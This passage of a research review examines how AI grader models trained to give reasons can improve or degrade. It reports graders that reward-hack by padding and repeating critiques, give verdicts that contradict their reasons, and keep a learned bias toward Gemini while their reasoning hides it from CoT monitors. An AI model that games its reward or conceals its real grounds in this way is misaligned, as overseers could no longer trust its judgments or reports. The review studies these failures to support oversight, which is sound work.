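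None of the three reinforcement-learning rules rewards a wrong verdict, however good its rationale, so the third judgment in the example would get no reward despite its fairly good reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested rewarding matching reasons even when the verdict was wrong. The average over the seven tests was 0.628, compared with 0.634 when only correct verdicts could earn the bonus. Later in training, the match between the grader's reasons and the human ones also stopped improving or declined.

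Leaving the label out of the reward gave mixed results. In a smaller experiment, the same team used a trained checker's score as the only reward on pairs without human critiques. For a Qwen grader, this worked slightly better than combining the checker's score with the known label (0.558 against 0.555). For a Llama grader, it worked worse (0.614 against 0.636), and on RewardBench 2 the score fell from 0.520 to 0.356. Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons and got verdicts that contradicted those reasons, as the next section discusses.

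A developer must also apply the rule consistently. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave the bonus on half of their training pairs and scored the other half on verdicts alone, as a developer might if only half of the data had human critiques. They report that this worked less well than scoring every pair on verdicts alone. They blame conflicting signals, since the same kind of judgment earned different rewards on different pairs. Using a checker to estimate the missing bonus raised the average from 0.535 to 0.555 for Qwen and from 0.617 to 0.636 for Llama.

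### What outcome-only training does to the reasons

Outcome-only training can make a grader's reasons worse while its verdicts improve, though it doesn't always. The accuracy of Lai and colleagues' 14B grader on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its spurious correctness rose from 40.0% to 46.9% on that test and by about nine points on each of the other two. The 8B grader changed much less. Its spurious correctness fell from 45.8% to 44.6% on HelpSteer3 and rose by one or two points on the other tests.

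Wang, Liu and colleagues compared a grader rewarded only for its verdicts with one also rewarded for its reasons. Both earned almost the same reward for their verdicts throughout training, so a developer watching only accuracy would have seen little difference. But the verdict-only grader's rationale score fell steadily and ended about 24% below the other's.

They then had DeepSeek-R1 label flaws in each reason. One-sided praise, which commends one answer without comparing it to the other, rose from 17.8% of reasons before training to 62.0% after outcome-only training. Reasons that concerned only style, or that nobody could verify from the answers, also became more common. The untrained grader had usually pointed to a particular error, but the outcome-only grader more often wrote that the code had "a logical error" without identifying it.

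The researchers suggest that the grader often picks a winner first and then praises it. That is plausible, but the flaw counts can't show it, for the reasons given earlier about faithfulness. They also suggest that a reward for verdicts does little to reinforce careful checking, because checking takes effort and only sometimes changes the verdict. This explanation doesn't depend on whether the grader picks the winner first.

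With the multiplied reward, one-sided praise fell to 0.05%. Part of this drop was built into the reward. The human lists that the team used contain only criticisms, so a grader had little to gain from praise, whether or not it was justified. Their other main result has a similar limit:

| Share of human reasons found | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
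| After outcome-only training | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| After training with the multiplied reward | 37.2% | 25.3% |

The large gain on HelpSteer3 is expected, because training rewarded the grader for matching human reasons from that collection. The creative-writing test used different annotators and a new kind of task. On that test, the multiplied reward improved the reasons by only 1.4 points, while outcome-only training made them seven points worse. Rewarding reasons may therefore do more to keep a grader's reasons from getting worse than to teach it reasons that carry over to new tasks.

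Wang, Wang and colleagues also found that the bonus-trained grader used a wider vocabulary, with 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, compared with 1,633 in those of the outcome-only grader. The bonus-trained grader used words such as "unusable", "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often, while the outcome-only grader made more use of "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful". A large vocabulary doesn't make a critique true, but words like "comprehensive" fit almost any winning answer.

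Sun and colleagues' method never shows the grader human reasons, yet the grader's score on the human lists from Wang, Liu and colleagues rose from 0.206 to 0.262 under the order-sensitive measure. Without the pairs from all-correct groups, it reached only 0.221. Conclusions that didn't follow from their premises fell from 21.5% of reasons to 3.3%, but claims that one answer was more correct, made without any evidence, fell only from 35.0% to 25.1%.

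### Do these graders train better models?

When a grader trains another model, that model receives only the grader's verdicts or scores. Better reasons can therefore help the model only if they come with better verdicts on its own answers.

Lai and colleagues tested this with a Qwen3-8B policy. For each prompt, the grader compared the policy's answer with one that another model had written in advance. The policy earned +1 if the grader preferred its answer and −1 otherwise, with a penalty for excessive length. All other settings were the same for every grader. The table gives the policy's scores before training and after training with each of four graders.

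| Test | Before | 8B, outcome-only | 8B, both must pass | 14B, outcome-only | 14B, both must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.6 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 67.6 | 58.3 | 64.2 | 64.8 | 67.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 60.9 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 57.1 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 50.8 | 47.4 | 51.5 | 50.1 | 49.4 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 32.0 | 30.3 | 26.9 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
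| WildBench (general) | 72.8 | 84.3 | 89.2 | 88.1 | 92.6 |
| Arena-Hard (general) | 26.5 | 53.1 | 59.5 | 55.9 | 60.2 |
| MultiChallenge (conversation) | 42.9 | 55.0 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
| Average | 53.9 | 57.6 | 59.7 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

At both sizes, the gated grader produced a policy that scored more than two points higher on average. Outcome-only training had hardly improved the policies that the graders produced. An untrained Qwen3-8B grader produced a policy averaging 58.1, compared with 57.6 after outcome-only training.

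The policy trained with the gated 8B grader scored 26.9 on following instructions, below both its starting score and its score with the outcome-only grader. It also did worse on long conversations than the policy trained with the outcome-only grader. The gate's clearest gains came on WildBench and Arena-Hard, where language models judge open-ended answers and may share the trained grader's preferences. On mathematics and science, the gate mainly reduced the losses that training caused.

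The gated 8B grader trained a better policy than the outcome-only grader, although their accuracy was almost the same. One explanation is that an accuracy test uses a fixed set of answers, while a policy changes its answers to raise its score. A bias toward bullet points may barely lower a grader's accuracy on the test, but a policy can exploit it by adding bullet points to bad answers. A grader that checks for factual errors is harder to exploit in this way.

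The other two teams that trained policies also found gains. Wang, Liu and colleagues used their 30B graders to train another model of the same size and tested it on Arena-Hard. Its creative-writing score was 62.0 with the outcome-only grader and 69.1 with the multiplied-reward grader, a difference well outside the margins of error. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 19.1 and 21.2, with overlapping margins of error.

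Wang, Wang and colleagues compared two policies, one trained with the bonus grader and one with the outcome-only grader. Averaged over four judges, the bonus-grader policy won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%. Its lead was 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as judge but only about 5.5 with Qwen3-Max. It also wrote shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain its lead.

They also used the graders to select the best of several answers, which involves no further training. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, the model solved 77.1% without selection. When the outcome-only grader chose from two, four and eight answers, the result fell to 76.3%, 75.8% and 75.0%. With the grader that had received the bonus for its reasons, the results were 77.0%, 81.0% and 86.0%. On Arena-Hard, however, the outcome-only grader did slightly better when choosing from two or four answers.

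### Does fidelity predict which grader will train a better model?

Lai and colleagues argue that developers should choose graders by fidelity, the share of pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons are right. On HelpSteer3, fidelity correlated at 0.95 with the average score of the policy each grader trained, compared with 0.37 for accuracy. On the other two tests, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.96 for fidelity and 0.38 and 0.22 for accuracy.

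These correlations appear to rest on seven graders: two untrained Qwen3 models, the four trained graders in the table above, and RRM-32B. With so few, the 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.99 for fidelity and from about −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the graders were unrelated, when six of the seven are versions of two models.

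One grader, RRM-32B, also creates most of the contrast between fidelity and accuracy. It had good accuracy but the lowest fidelity of the seven, and its policy got worse during training. Without it, the HelpSteer3 correlation is still about 0.90 for fidelity, but rises from 0.37 to about 0.81 for accuracy. So the data support fidelity as a useful predictor, but the claim that accuracy predicts little depends on one failure. Avoiding such failures may still be the best reason to measure fidelity, because RRM-32B's accuracy didn't predict this one.

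### Do graders need to give reasons at all?

A traditional reward model gives a number without reasons, and at small sizes it can be the better grader. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' tests, three number-only models with 8 billion parameters (8B) averaged between 65.7% and 68.7%, while the 7B grader trained with the bonus averaged 63.4%. The order reversed at larger sizes, where a 32B grader trained with the bonus averaged 73.0% and a 70B number-only model averaged 71.8%.

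At least two of the small number-only models were built on Llama 3.1, while the 7B grader was built on a Qwen model that averaged only 52.1% before training. Because the starting models differed, the comparison is a poor test of whether writing reasons helps, though it is a fair guide to which finished model to use.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the answer also depends on the test. On RewardBench, an older benchmark, the number-only ArmoRM scored 90.4% and their own 8B grader scored 86.1%. On RM-Bench, which penalizes models misled by style, ArmoRM scored 67.7% and their grader scored 76.1%. For judging images, *RationalRewards* (2026) reports that an 8B model that writes reasons beat every open number-only model on three benchmarks.

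Number-only models are a problem for the strict view that a verdict should count only if its reasons support it. ArmoRM gives no reasons, so a gate on finished verdicts would discard all of its verdicts, including many correct ones. A developer who accepts ArmoRM's verdicts because they are usually right needs another argument for rejecting an equally accurate grader whose stated reasons are bad. The policy-training results provide one, since they suggest that bad reasons can be a sign of grading habits that a policy will exploit. Number-only models may have the same habits, but they give no reasons that could reveal them.

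### Replications and null results

There is little independent evidence. On RM-Bench, Sun and colleagues found that Lai and colleagues' gated 8B grader scored 72.8%, while their own outcome-only grader, built from the same Qwen3-8B model, scored 73.5%. On JudgeBench, the two were almost equal, at 48.6% and 48.3%. This isn't a failed replication, because the graders had different training data and Sun and colleagues did not test Lai and colleagues' outcome-only version. But it shows that adding a gate doesn't guarantee a better grader than training on verdicts alone.

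*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) reports a clearer null result. It used a gated reward to train models that answer questions, but the reward did not improve accuracy on new questions over ordinary GRPO. In one small trial with 100 questions, the gated version answered 19 correctly and the ordinary version answered 18. Removing any single part of the reward changed the result by at most one question.

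These runs were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and some used only two attempts per question. With two attempts, GRPO gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1 however large the gap between them, which discards most of the detail in a reasoning score. The paper concludes that such scores are more useful for excluding bad candidates than for adding to a training reward.

Comparing published scores across papers doesn't fill the gap. Wang, Liu and colleagues list a grader called GRAM-R² at 81.0% on JudgeBench, while Sun and colleagues give it 43.7%. Sun and colleagues' figure includes a verdict only if the grader picks the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25% instead of 50%. Even within their comparison, the scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from the earlier paper. RM-Bench has a similar problem, with GRAM-R² at 85.7% in one paper and 69.8% in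 the other. Comparing the multiplied reward's 82.0% on JudgeBench with the ranking rule's 52.0% would therefore reveal almost nothing about the two rules.

### Is a gate better than a bonus?

No experiment seems to have compared training under a gate with training under a bonus using the same model, pairs and checker. Developers have started choosing between the two anyway. Chen and colleagues adopted multiplication, as did *AdaGuard* (2026), which trains graders to check whether text complies with safety policies. AdaGuard's system can either add a reasoning score to the reward or multiply the correctness reward by that score, and the reported results use multiplication.

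In theory, a bonus works better early in training and a strict gate works better later. Before training, Lai and colleagues' 8B grader gave a correct verdict with matching reasons on about 40% of HelpSteer3 pairs, but some pairs are much harder than others. If a grader has a 5% chance of passing both checks on a hard pair, all eight attempts will fail about two times in three. Under GRPO, a strict gate then provides no training signal, while a bonus still trains the grader toward the correct verdict. Later, when most verdicts are correct and most groups contain a good rationale, the gate discourages the remaining lucky guesses more strongly than the bonus does.

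If the checker wrongly fails a sound rationale, a strict gate treats a correct, well-reasoned judgment as a mistake, while a bonus only gives it a smaller reward. Such errors were probably common on HelpSteer3 with the open checker that Lai and colleagues used in training, since it matched Gemini 3 Pro's decisions only imperfectly there. Their gated graders still improved, so a strict gate can work despite some errors, but a bonus might have worked better with the same checker.

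## How can a grader game a check on its reasons?

A grader rewarded for its reasons can increase its reward either by judging better or by writing whatever raises the checker's score. Raising a reward in a way that defeats its purpose is called reward hacking, and both Wang teams encountered it while training their graders.

### Contradiction, padding and repetition

When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a grader only for its reasons, it began to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons. They attribute this to the lack of an incentive for the verdict, since a list of criticisms that matched the human list earned full reward whichever answer the grader then named. Both teams' reward rules prevent this by giving no credit for reasons that come with a wrong verdict.

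But neither rule rewards the connection between the reasons and the verdict. A grader could always pick the longer answer, separately list real faults in the shorter one, and earn full credit whenever the longer answer is better.

Wang, Wang and colleagues first scored critiques by recall, the share of the human points that a critique covers. Recall does not penalize wrong or trivial points, so the grader learned to write far too many points. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. The team therefore switched to F1, which also takes into account the share of the grader's own points that match human ones.

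In longer runs, the grader found another way to raise its score by repeating identical critiques. Its responses became very long and its reward for reasons rose implausibly, while its reward for verdicts fell. The team doesn't explain how repetition raised the score, but simple arithmetic suggests one way. Suppose the human critique makes two key points:

| Grader's critique | Recall | F1 if repeats count as matches | F1 if each human point can match only once |
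|---|---|---|---|
| One matching point, one other | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two matching points, 18 others | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| One matching point written three times, one other | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

A critique needs an F1 above 0.5 to pass, so the first critique fails. Writing its one good point three times would make it pass unless the checker detects the repetition. Wang, Wang and colleagues now instruct the matching model to look for repeated arguments first.

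Wang, Liu and colleagues match reasons one-to-one, so a second copy of a point has nothing left to match. But a grader can still raise its training score by padding its list. The score measures precision only where a reason matches, so extra points at the end of the list never lower it. They limit the number of reasons when they test graders but not when they train them. In the earlier example with four human reasons, a grader whose first and third reasons matched scored 0.42. If it adds seven more guesses and the last one matches, its score rises to 0.49. The team reports no such padding, and late matches add little to the score, but a cap during training would be an easy precaution.

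The model that splits a critique into points can also remove padding before the matching starts, by tidying the critique up. To prevent this, *EnGRICH* (2026) instructs the model to keep every vague, unsupported or repeated claim and to quote the exact words behind each one. The model doesn't see the human reasons or the correct choice, so it can't turn a vague remark into the point that the human made. The instructions also tell it to treat the critique as data, which guards against a critique that contains orders to the checker.

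### When the checker falls behind

Most of Wang, Wang and colleagues' training pairs had no human critique, so a trained checker had to predict the matching score. They found that a checker trained only once, before the grader's own training, started out accurate but got steadily worse. It had learned from the grader's early critiques, but the grader's way of writing them had since changed.

Their remedy is to retrain the checker at every step. The grader judges a new batch of pairs, and the matching model scores its critiques of the pairs that have human comments. The checker learns from these scores before it evaluates the remaining critiques. This kept the checker's accuracy high throughout training.

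Replacing a fixed checker with an updated one improved the graders modestly, raising the average over seven tests from 0.549 to 0.555 for the Qwen grader and from 0.627 to 0.636 for the Llama grader. Updating the checker too aggressively reduced the Qwen grader's average to 0.541, perhaps because the standard changed too fast for the grader to learn from it.

Updating keeps the checker close to the matching score but can't correct faults in that score. If the matching model gives credit for repetition, an updated checker will learn to do the same. The reward limits the damage by using the checker's prediction only to set the size of the bonus, so a wrong verdict earns nothing even if the checker is completely fooled.

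### Can training teach a model to hide its real reasons?

Padding and repetition are easy to spot by reading the critiques. A harder problem would be a grader that learned to write reasons its checker accepts while still deciding on other grounds. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) distinguishes two forms of this, unfaithful reasoning and motivated reasoning. In motivated reasoning, the model bends its reasoning towards a conclusion chosen in advance, though it may still follow that reasoning. A check on reasons could encourage either form.

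The same paper cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues as evidence that a model rewarded or penalized for the trustworthiness of its reasoning may obscure that reasoning and continue the bad behaviour. The study examined models that wrote code and exploited flawed tests, not graders.

Yan and Hewitt (2026) found in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that reasoning can become misleading even when nobody rewards or penalizes it. In one of their three tasks, graders divided one point between two answers that people had rated as equally good, one from Google's Gemini and one from Anthropic's Claude. They trained one copy of each grader to split the point evenly and another to give Gemini's answer 0.9. Both rewards depended only on the scores.

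The three graders trained on the biased reward favoured Gemini in 93% to 100% of cases. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read each grader's reasoning to detect whether the grader was pursuing something other than the stated task. Yan and Hewitt score the monitor by multiplying the share of the biased grader's cases it flagged by the share of the fair grader's cases it left alone. A perfect score is 1, and this monitor scored between 0.01 and 0.04. It caught no more of the biased grading than the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, because the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer.

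The reasoning often ended with the scores. When the researchers gave the reasoning to an untrained copy of the model, the copy repeated those scores. A test that replaces a grader's reasoning could therefore show that the verdict depends on the reasoning and still miss the bias.

The other two tasks, which did not involve grading, had similar results. Models rewarded for exceeding a word limit wrote up to three times the permitted length, even though their reasoning was mostly about staying within it. Across all three tasks, the monitor flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the faulty reward.

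A developer therefore can't avoid the problem by going back to outcome-only training. If the labels are biased, a grader can learn the bias and still write about accuracy in its reasons, as instructed.

Adding a reward for reasons might sometimes make this worse. Yan and Hewitt cite Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) for the finding that reasoning can become less revealing when the reward for it conflicts with the reward for the output. Suppose annotators tend to prefer longer answers but write only about accuracy. A grader trained on their labels and reasons then gets the most reward by favoring longer answers while discussing accuracy. If annotators do choose on accuracy, the two rewards agree, and the grader's stated reasons are less likely to hide its actual ones. Nobody seems to have tested this directly on graders.

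Developers might try to keep a grader's private reasoning honest by scoring only the rationale it publishes. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) hypothesizes that training on outcomes teaches a model to omit hints from its answer while leaving it free to mention them in its private reasoning. However, Drori and colleagues (2025) found, according to Yan and Hewitt, that training on outputs alone can obscure the private reasoning too, because the same model writes both.

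### Training can also make reasoning more revealing

Yan and Hewitt partly reversed the effect without telling the model what was wrong with its reward. They saved outputs and rewards from the first training run and had another model propose descriptions of what the reward favoured. They kept the description that most helped an untrained model earn reward. In a second run, they added this description to the prompt for half of the attempts. They trained the model on those attempts as if the prompt had not included it, so that the model learned to state the aim itself.

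| Grader | Favoured Gemini, before | Monitor's score, before | Favoured Gemini, after | Monitor's score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 0.01 | 100% | 0.22 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.44 |
| Nemotron | 93% | 0.02 | 100% | 0.15 |

The graders became more open about their bias but kept it. The monitor also raised more false alarms about the fair graders, which had learned to say they were aiming for a near-tie regardless of quality. The description may be more useful than the confession, because for the biased graders it correctly stated that the reward favoured Gemini whatever the quality of the answer, and a developer who read that could fix the reward.

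*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a more general success, though not with graders. Its method trains a model to give reasoning that carries more information about its output, without using monitor feedback or examples of bad behaviour. This restored useful signals in models whose reasoning had become compressed or evasive, and helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour on three benchmarks. The paper leaves open whether the benefit would survive further training or pressure to evade a monitor. Predicting the output is also too weak an aim for a grader, because a rationale that simply states the verdict predicts it perfectly without explaining it.

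Rewarding disclosure directly has a different drawback. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) gives models prompts that contain a cue pointing towards a particular answer. One model checks whether the answer follows the cue, and a separate call checks whether the reasoning openly gives the cue as a reason. The rewards are:

| | Reasoning cites the cue | Reasoning doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer follows the cue | +4 | −2 |
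| Answer doesn't follow it | −2 | 0 |

If a model that follows the cue admits this with probability d, its average reward is 4d − 2(1 − d), or 6d − 2. This is more than the 0 it would get for ignoring the cue whenever d is above one third. The reward therefore encourages the model to be influenced by the cue as well as to be honest about it. A developer who used this reward with the date labels described earlier could teach a grader to prefer newer-looking answers and say so.

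The best contrary evidence from graders comes from Sun and colleagues. They rewarded sound, well-supported rationales, and the rationales then changed more often when an edit changed the facts. A grader that had only learned to sound convincing would have been unlikely to improve on that test, though the result doesn't rule out hidden grounds for the verdicts.

### What happens when judges have to write reasons?

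Judges also write reasons for readers who may overturn their decisions. According to Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, writing is supposed to make judges think more carefully, and having their reasons on record is supposed to make them more accountable.

In *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, Liu (2016) tested whether writing reasons reduces bias among 145 serving judges in China. In one case, three men on a motorcycle robbed a woman. She chased them in her car and hit them, and one died. The judges had to decide whether this was lawful self-defence or manslaughter. Some also read that she was an official and that the stolen money was a bribe, which had no bearing on the question. The table shows the average sentence in years.

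| Procedure | Bribe mentioned | Bribe not mentioned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Wait one minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Writing reasons first seems to have removed about three quarters of the bias, though the groups were small and the reduction was only marginally significant. Judges who wrote first still took relevant facts into account. In a theft case, a previous conviction, which Chinese law treats as a ground for a longer sentence, added about a year whether or not the judges wrote their reasons first.

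A one-minute wait worked about as well as writing, which suggests that the benefit came from thinking for longer and not from the text. In another experiment, Liu told some judges that law students would discuss their anonymous opinions, but these judges' decisions did not differ detectably from those of other judges. The stimulus may have been too weak, but the result doesn't support the idea that expecting a reader makes a decision fairer.

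Liu's experiments therefore support having graders reason before they decide, but they provide little evidence about training graders on a checker's score, because none of the judges received a higher reward for reasons that a reader liked.

Who writes the reasons may matter too. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, found that delegating the writing, as judges do when law clerks draft their opinions, reinforced bias. A grading system divides the work similarly when one model picks the winner and another explains the choice, so a polished explanation from the second model should not make anyone more confident in the first model's choice.

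Other experiments show that a judge's written reasons may reveal little about what influenced the decision. Liu describes one by Spamann and Klöhn in which judges convicted an unsympathetic defendant more often than a sympathetic one. Their written reasons discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) studied Chinese judges, who are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. The judges typically read precedents before the statutes and seemed to be significantly influenced by them, but rarely mentioned them in their reasons. The rule about acceptable reasons changed what the judges wrote without removing the influence of precedent.

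Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied how judges justify decisions affected by an improper influence. The judges interpreted legal standards strategically, found or denied causation, and drew different conclusions from the same facts. In a single opinion, each technique can look like ordinary legal reasoning. A reader would have to compare opinions in similar cases to notice that the standard had changed with the judge's sympathies.

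The same comparison works for graders. A grader might praise detail when Gemini's answer is longer than Claude's and brevity when it is shorter. Either rationale could pass a check on its own, but together they suggest a preference for Gemini that appears in neither.

### Does a check on reasons whitewash bad decisions?

Eidelson considers the further objection that checking explanations can help hide the motives behind a decision. In the census and DACA cases, the Supreme Court rejected the Trump administration's explanations but made no serious effort to establish its actual reasons. The legal scholar Jennifer Chacón argues that this approach whitewashed racial animus. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion in the census case never mentions Hispanics or Latinos, despite what Chacón describes as an apparent intent to increase white political power at the expense of communities of color.

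Eidelson thinks this criticism of the Court is right but doubts it is a reason to stop reviewing explanations. If nobody had challenged the explanations, the majority would probably have upheld both policies rather than struck them down for racial animus. A limited check that stopped some bad policies was better than none, as long as people did not mistake it for a complete one.

That reply is weaker for graders, because their developers have an alternative that the Court's majority was unwilling to use. Developers can change the name on an essay or the label on an answer and see whether the verdict changes. If a developer skips that test because the grader's rationales score well, the check on reasons has made the bias harder to find.

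Eidelson also explains how outsiders can use inconsistent explanations to catch an official. In the State Farm case, the government gave safety reasons for withdrawing its car-safety rule. But it had earlier cited the car industry's difficulties, and the White House had announced the proposal as one of several "Actions to Help the U.S. Auto Industry". Both courts noted the earlier justification. Developers can likewise compare a grader's published rationale with its private reasoning, though training that rewarded agreement between the two would make the comparison less useful.

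### How to tell better judgment from better prose

When a grader's rationale score rises, its text has moved closer to what the checker rewards. Better judgment may be the cause, but the score alone can't show that. If verdict accuracy falls at the same time, as it did in the runs where the grader repeated itself, that is a strong warning. Steady accuracy is less reassuring, because the graders that Yan and Hewitt trained very consistently gave the verdicts their reward favoured.

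A first precaution is to test the grader with a different checker and different annotators from those used in training. Wang, Liu and colleagues used one of Alibaba's Qwen models as the checker during training and DeepSeek-R1 for the final test, so their grader had not just learned to give reasons that one model accepts. But its large gain in matching human reasons nearly disappeared on creative writing with new annotators, so most of the gain was specific to the training data or its annotators' habits.

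Another test is whether a critique helps someone improve the answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues had two graders criticize the same pairs of answers, then told Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a new answer guided only by the critiques. On the programming problems in HumanEval+, 87.2% of the new answers were correct with critiques from the grader rewarded for its reasons, and 82.3% with critiques from the outcome-only grader. On MATH-500, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. These differences are small. Gemini could have fixed some errors by itself, but it had the same opportunity with both sets of critiques.

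This test works best if whoever compares the old and new answers doesn't see the critique. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), a judge scores the revision 1 if it is better, 0.5 if it is about equal and 0 if it is worse, without reading the critique that prompted it. A useless critique therefore can't raise the score by impressing the judge.

Developers can also measure behaviour that training did not reward. Sun and colleagues never trained their graders on swapped pairs or rewarded them for consistency, so the order of the answers was a fair test:

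| Qwen3-8B grader | Accuracy | Same choice in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.2% | 67.9% |
| After imitating high-scoring judgments | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| After also learning to prefer better judgments to worse ones | 71.5% | 81.4% |

Imitation made the grader more accurate but hardly more consistent. Its consistency improved mostly when it learned from comparisons between better and worse judgments. Some of those comparisons were between right and wrong verdicts, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the rationales. But better prose alone would not have made the grader less sensitive to order.

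Swapping labels is a similar test, and it can detect changes in a grader's reasons even when the verdict stays the same. Tapwal and colleagues swap the labels on two summaries, keep only the cases where the grader's choice doesn't change, and measure how far its explanation moves towards the new labels. If the grader's reasons come from the summaries, they shouldn't change with the labels. All these tests become less useful if developers use them as rewards, because the grader can then learn to pass them too.

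The checker also needs to be tested. A developer can deliberately train one copy of a grader on biased labels, as Yan and Hewitt did, and another on fair ones. If the checker gives both copies' rationales similar scores, a high score is not evidence that a grader is free of that bias.

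## What should happen to a verdict whose reasons fail?

When a rationale fails its check, the developer has to decide what to do with the verdict. Most of the five main options resemble something a court can do.

| Choice | Closest legal remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the verdict | Setting a decision aside | Correct verdicts are lost |
| Run the grader again | Remand, or sending a decision back | More computation |
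| Keep it at lower weight | None | Someone must estimate how often such verdicts are right |
| Keep it while seeking new reasons | Remand without vacatur | A wrong verdict does harm in the meantime |
| Pass the case to a person | A new decision by someone else | Time and wages |

When American courts send a decision back to an agency, they usually set it aside, which is called vacatur, but they sometimes leave it in force while the agency works on a better explanation. In Allied-Signal v. NRC (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington based this choice on how much the flaw made it doubt the agency's decision and how much disruption it would cause by cancelling something the agency might soon restore.

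Eidelson suggests that the Supreme Court's recent emphasis on political accountability could undermine this remedy. In Regents, the Court made the administration start over, partly so that the public could respond in time. An agency whose decision stays in force has less reason to hurry or reconsider.

Like an agency's late reasons, new reasons for a grader's verdict are worth little if the model writing them can see that verdict. The developer should therefore hide the old verdict from that model, withdraw the verdict if a fresh comparison gives a different result, and count every rerun, not just the first one that passes.

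### What would a check keep out of 1,000 verdicts?

Lai and colleagues trained a 14B grader on outcomes alone. On HelpSteer3 it judged about 75.5% of pairs correctly, but its reasons failed for 46.9% of those correct verdicts. Out of 1,000 verdicts, 401 would be correct with matching reasons, 354 correct with failing reasons, and 245 wrong.

Wang, Wang and colleagues found that wrong verdicts almost always come with flawed critiques, so suppose 95% of the wrong verdicts in the illustration fail the check. Then 233 fail and 12 pass.

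The table shows what would happen if the developer discarded every verdict whose reasons failed. It assumes that an imperfect checker makes mistakes equally often on good and bad rationales. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate was close to 25% when it judged critiques without a reference.

| Check on reasons | Verdicts kept | Share of kept verdicts that are correct | Correct verdicts discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
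| None | 1,000 | 75.5% | 0 |
| Perfect | 413 | 97% | 354 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 430 | 92% | 359 |
| Wrong 25% of the time | 457 | 85% | 366 |

Even the perfect check discards nearly half of the correct verdicts. The result also depends on the assumption that 95% of wrong verdicts have failing reasons. If only 80% did, the perfect check would keep 450 verdicts, and 89% of them would be correct.

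The first two checks also rely on reference reasons, which Lai and colleagues took from known labels or human reviews. Anyone who has such a reference already knows which answer is better and hardly needs the grader's verdict. A developer who uses a grader on new answers usually has no reference, so their results will probably be closer to the last row.

Discarding also wastes information, because 60% of the verdicts that fail the perfect check are correct. That is better than a coin toss. If a developer combines several independent verdicts on the same question, the best weight for each depends on its probability p of being right:

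weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

This gives a weight of about 3.5 to a verdict that passes the perfect check (401 right, 12 wrong) and 0.4 to one that fails (354 right, 233 wrong). A failed verdict should therefore get roughly an eighth of the weight of a passing one. If the checker is wrong 10% of the time, a failure is weaker evidence, and the fraction rises to about a fifth. A developer needs a sample of cases where the right verdict is known to calculate these weights.

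### Are the discarded verdicts a fair sample?

Probably not. The same grader's reasons failed for 29.0% of its correct verdicts on RewardBench 2, against 46.9% on HelpSteer3 and 45.7% on PPE-Preference. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 verdicts from each and applies a perfect check, again assuming that 95% of wrong verdicts fail:

| Source | Share before the check | Verdicts kept | Share after the check |
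|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 33% | 631 | 45% |
| HelpSteer3 | 33% | 413 | 29% |
| PPE-Preference | 33% | 373 | 26% |

RewardBench 2 is the easiest of the three to predict, and many of its pairs contain an obvious error. Training a model on the remaining verdicts would expose it to more of these clear cases and fewer in which people's preferences are hard to predict. Some of that shift is good, because the grader was wrong more often on the hard cases. But the check would also remove correct verdicts whose reasons were valid but different from the reference, and those are likely to be most common where people can reasonably prefer an answer for several reasons.

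A developer can check whether discarding verdicts has skewed the data by comparing the share kept for each topic, language and type of request. Collecting more examples from the depleted groups would restore the balance between groups, but the verdicts kept within each group may still be the easy ones.

### What does checking cost?

Wang, Wang and colleagues timed a single training step with and without rewards for reasons. The table gives the times in seconds.

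| Grader | Verdicts only | Reasons too, run in parallel | Reasons too, run in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 156 | 196 | 289 |
| 32B | 655 | 766 | 874 |

An outside model scores finished critiques while the grader is still writing others, which keeps the added time to 26% for the smaller grader and 17% for the larger one. For the larger grader, matching critiques with human comments adds only about five seconds. Almost all the rest of the added time comes from updating and running the trained checker that scores pairs without human comments.

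Using the outside model also costs money. The team tested three models for this job, priced at $0.60, $2 and $15 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and chose the $2 one. If a checker writes 500 tokens about each rationale, 1,000 checks cost between $0.30 and $7.50, not counting the text it reads. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling fast, so this part of the cost should matter less each year.

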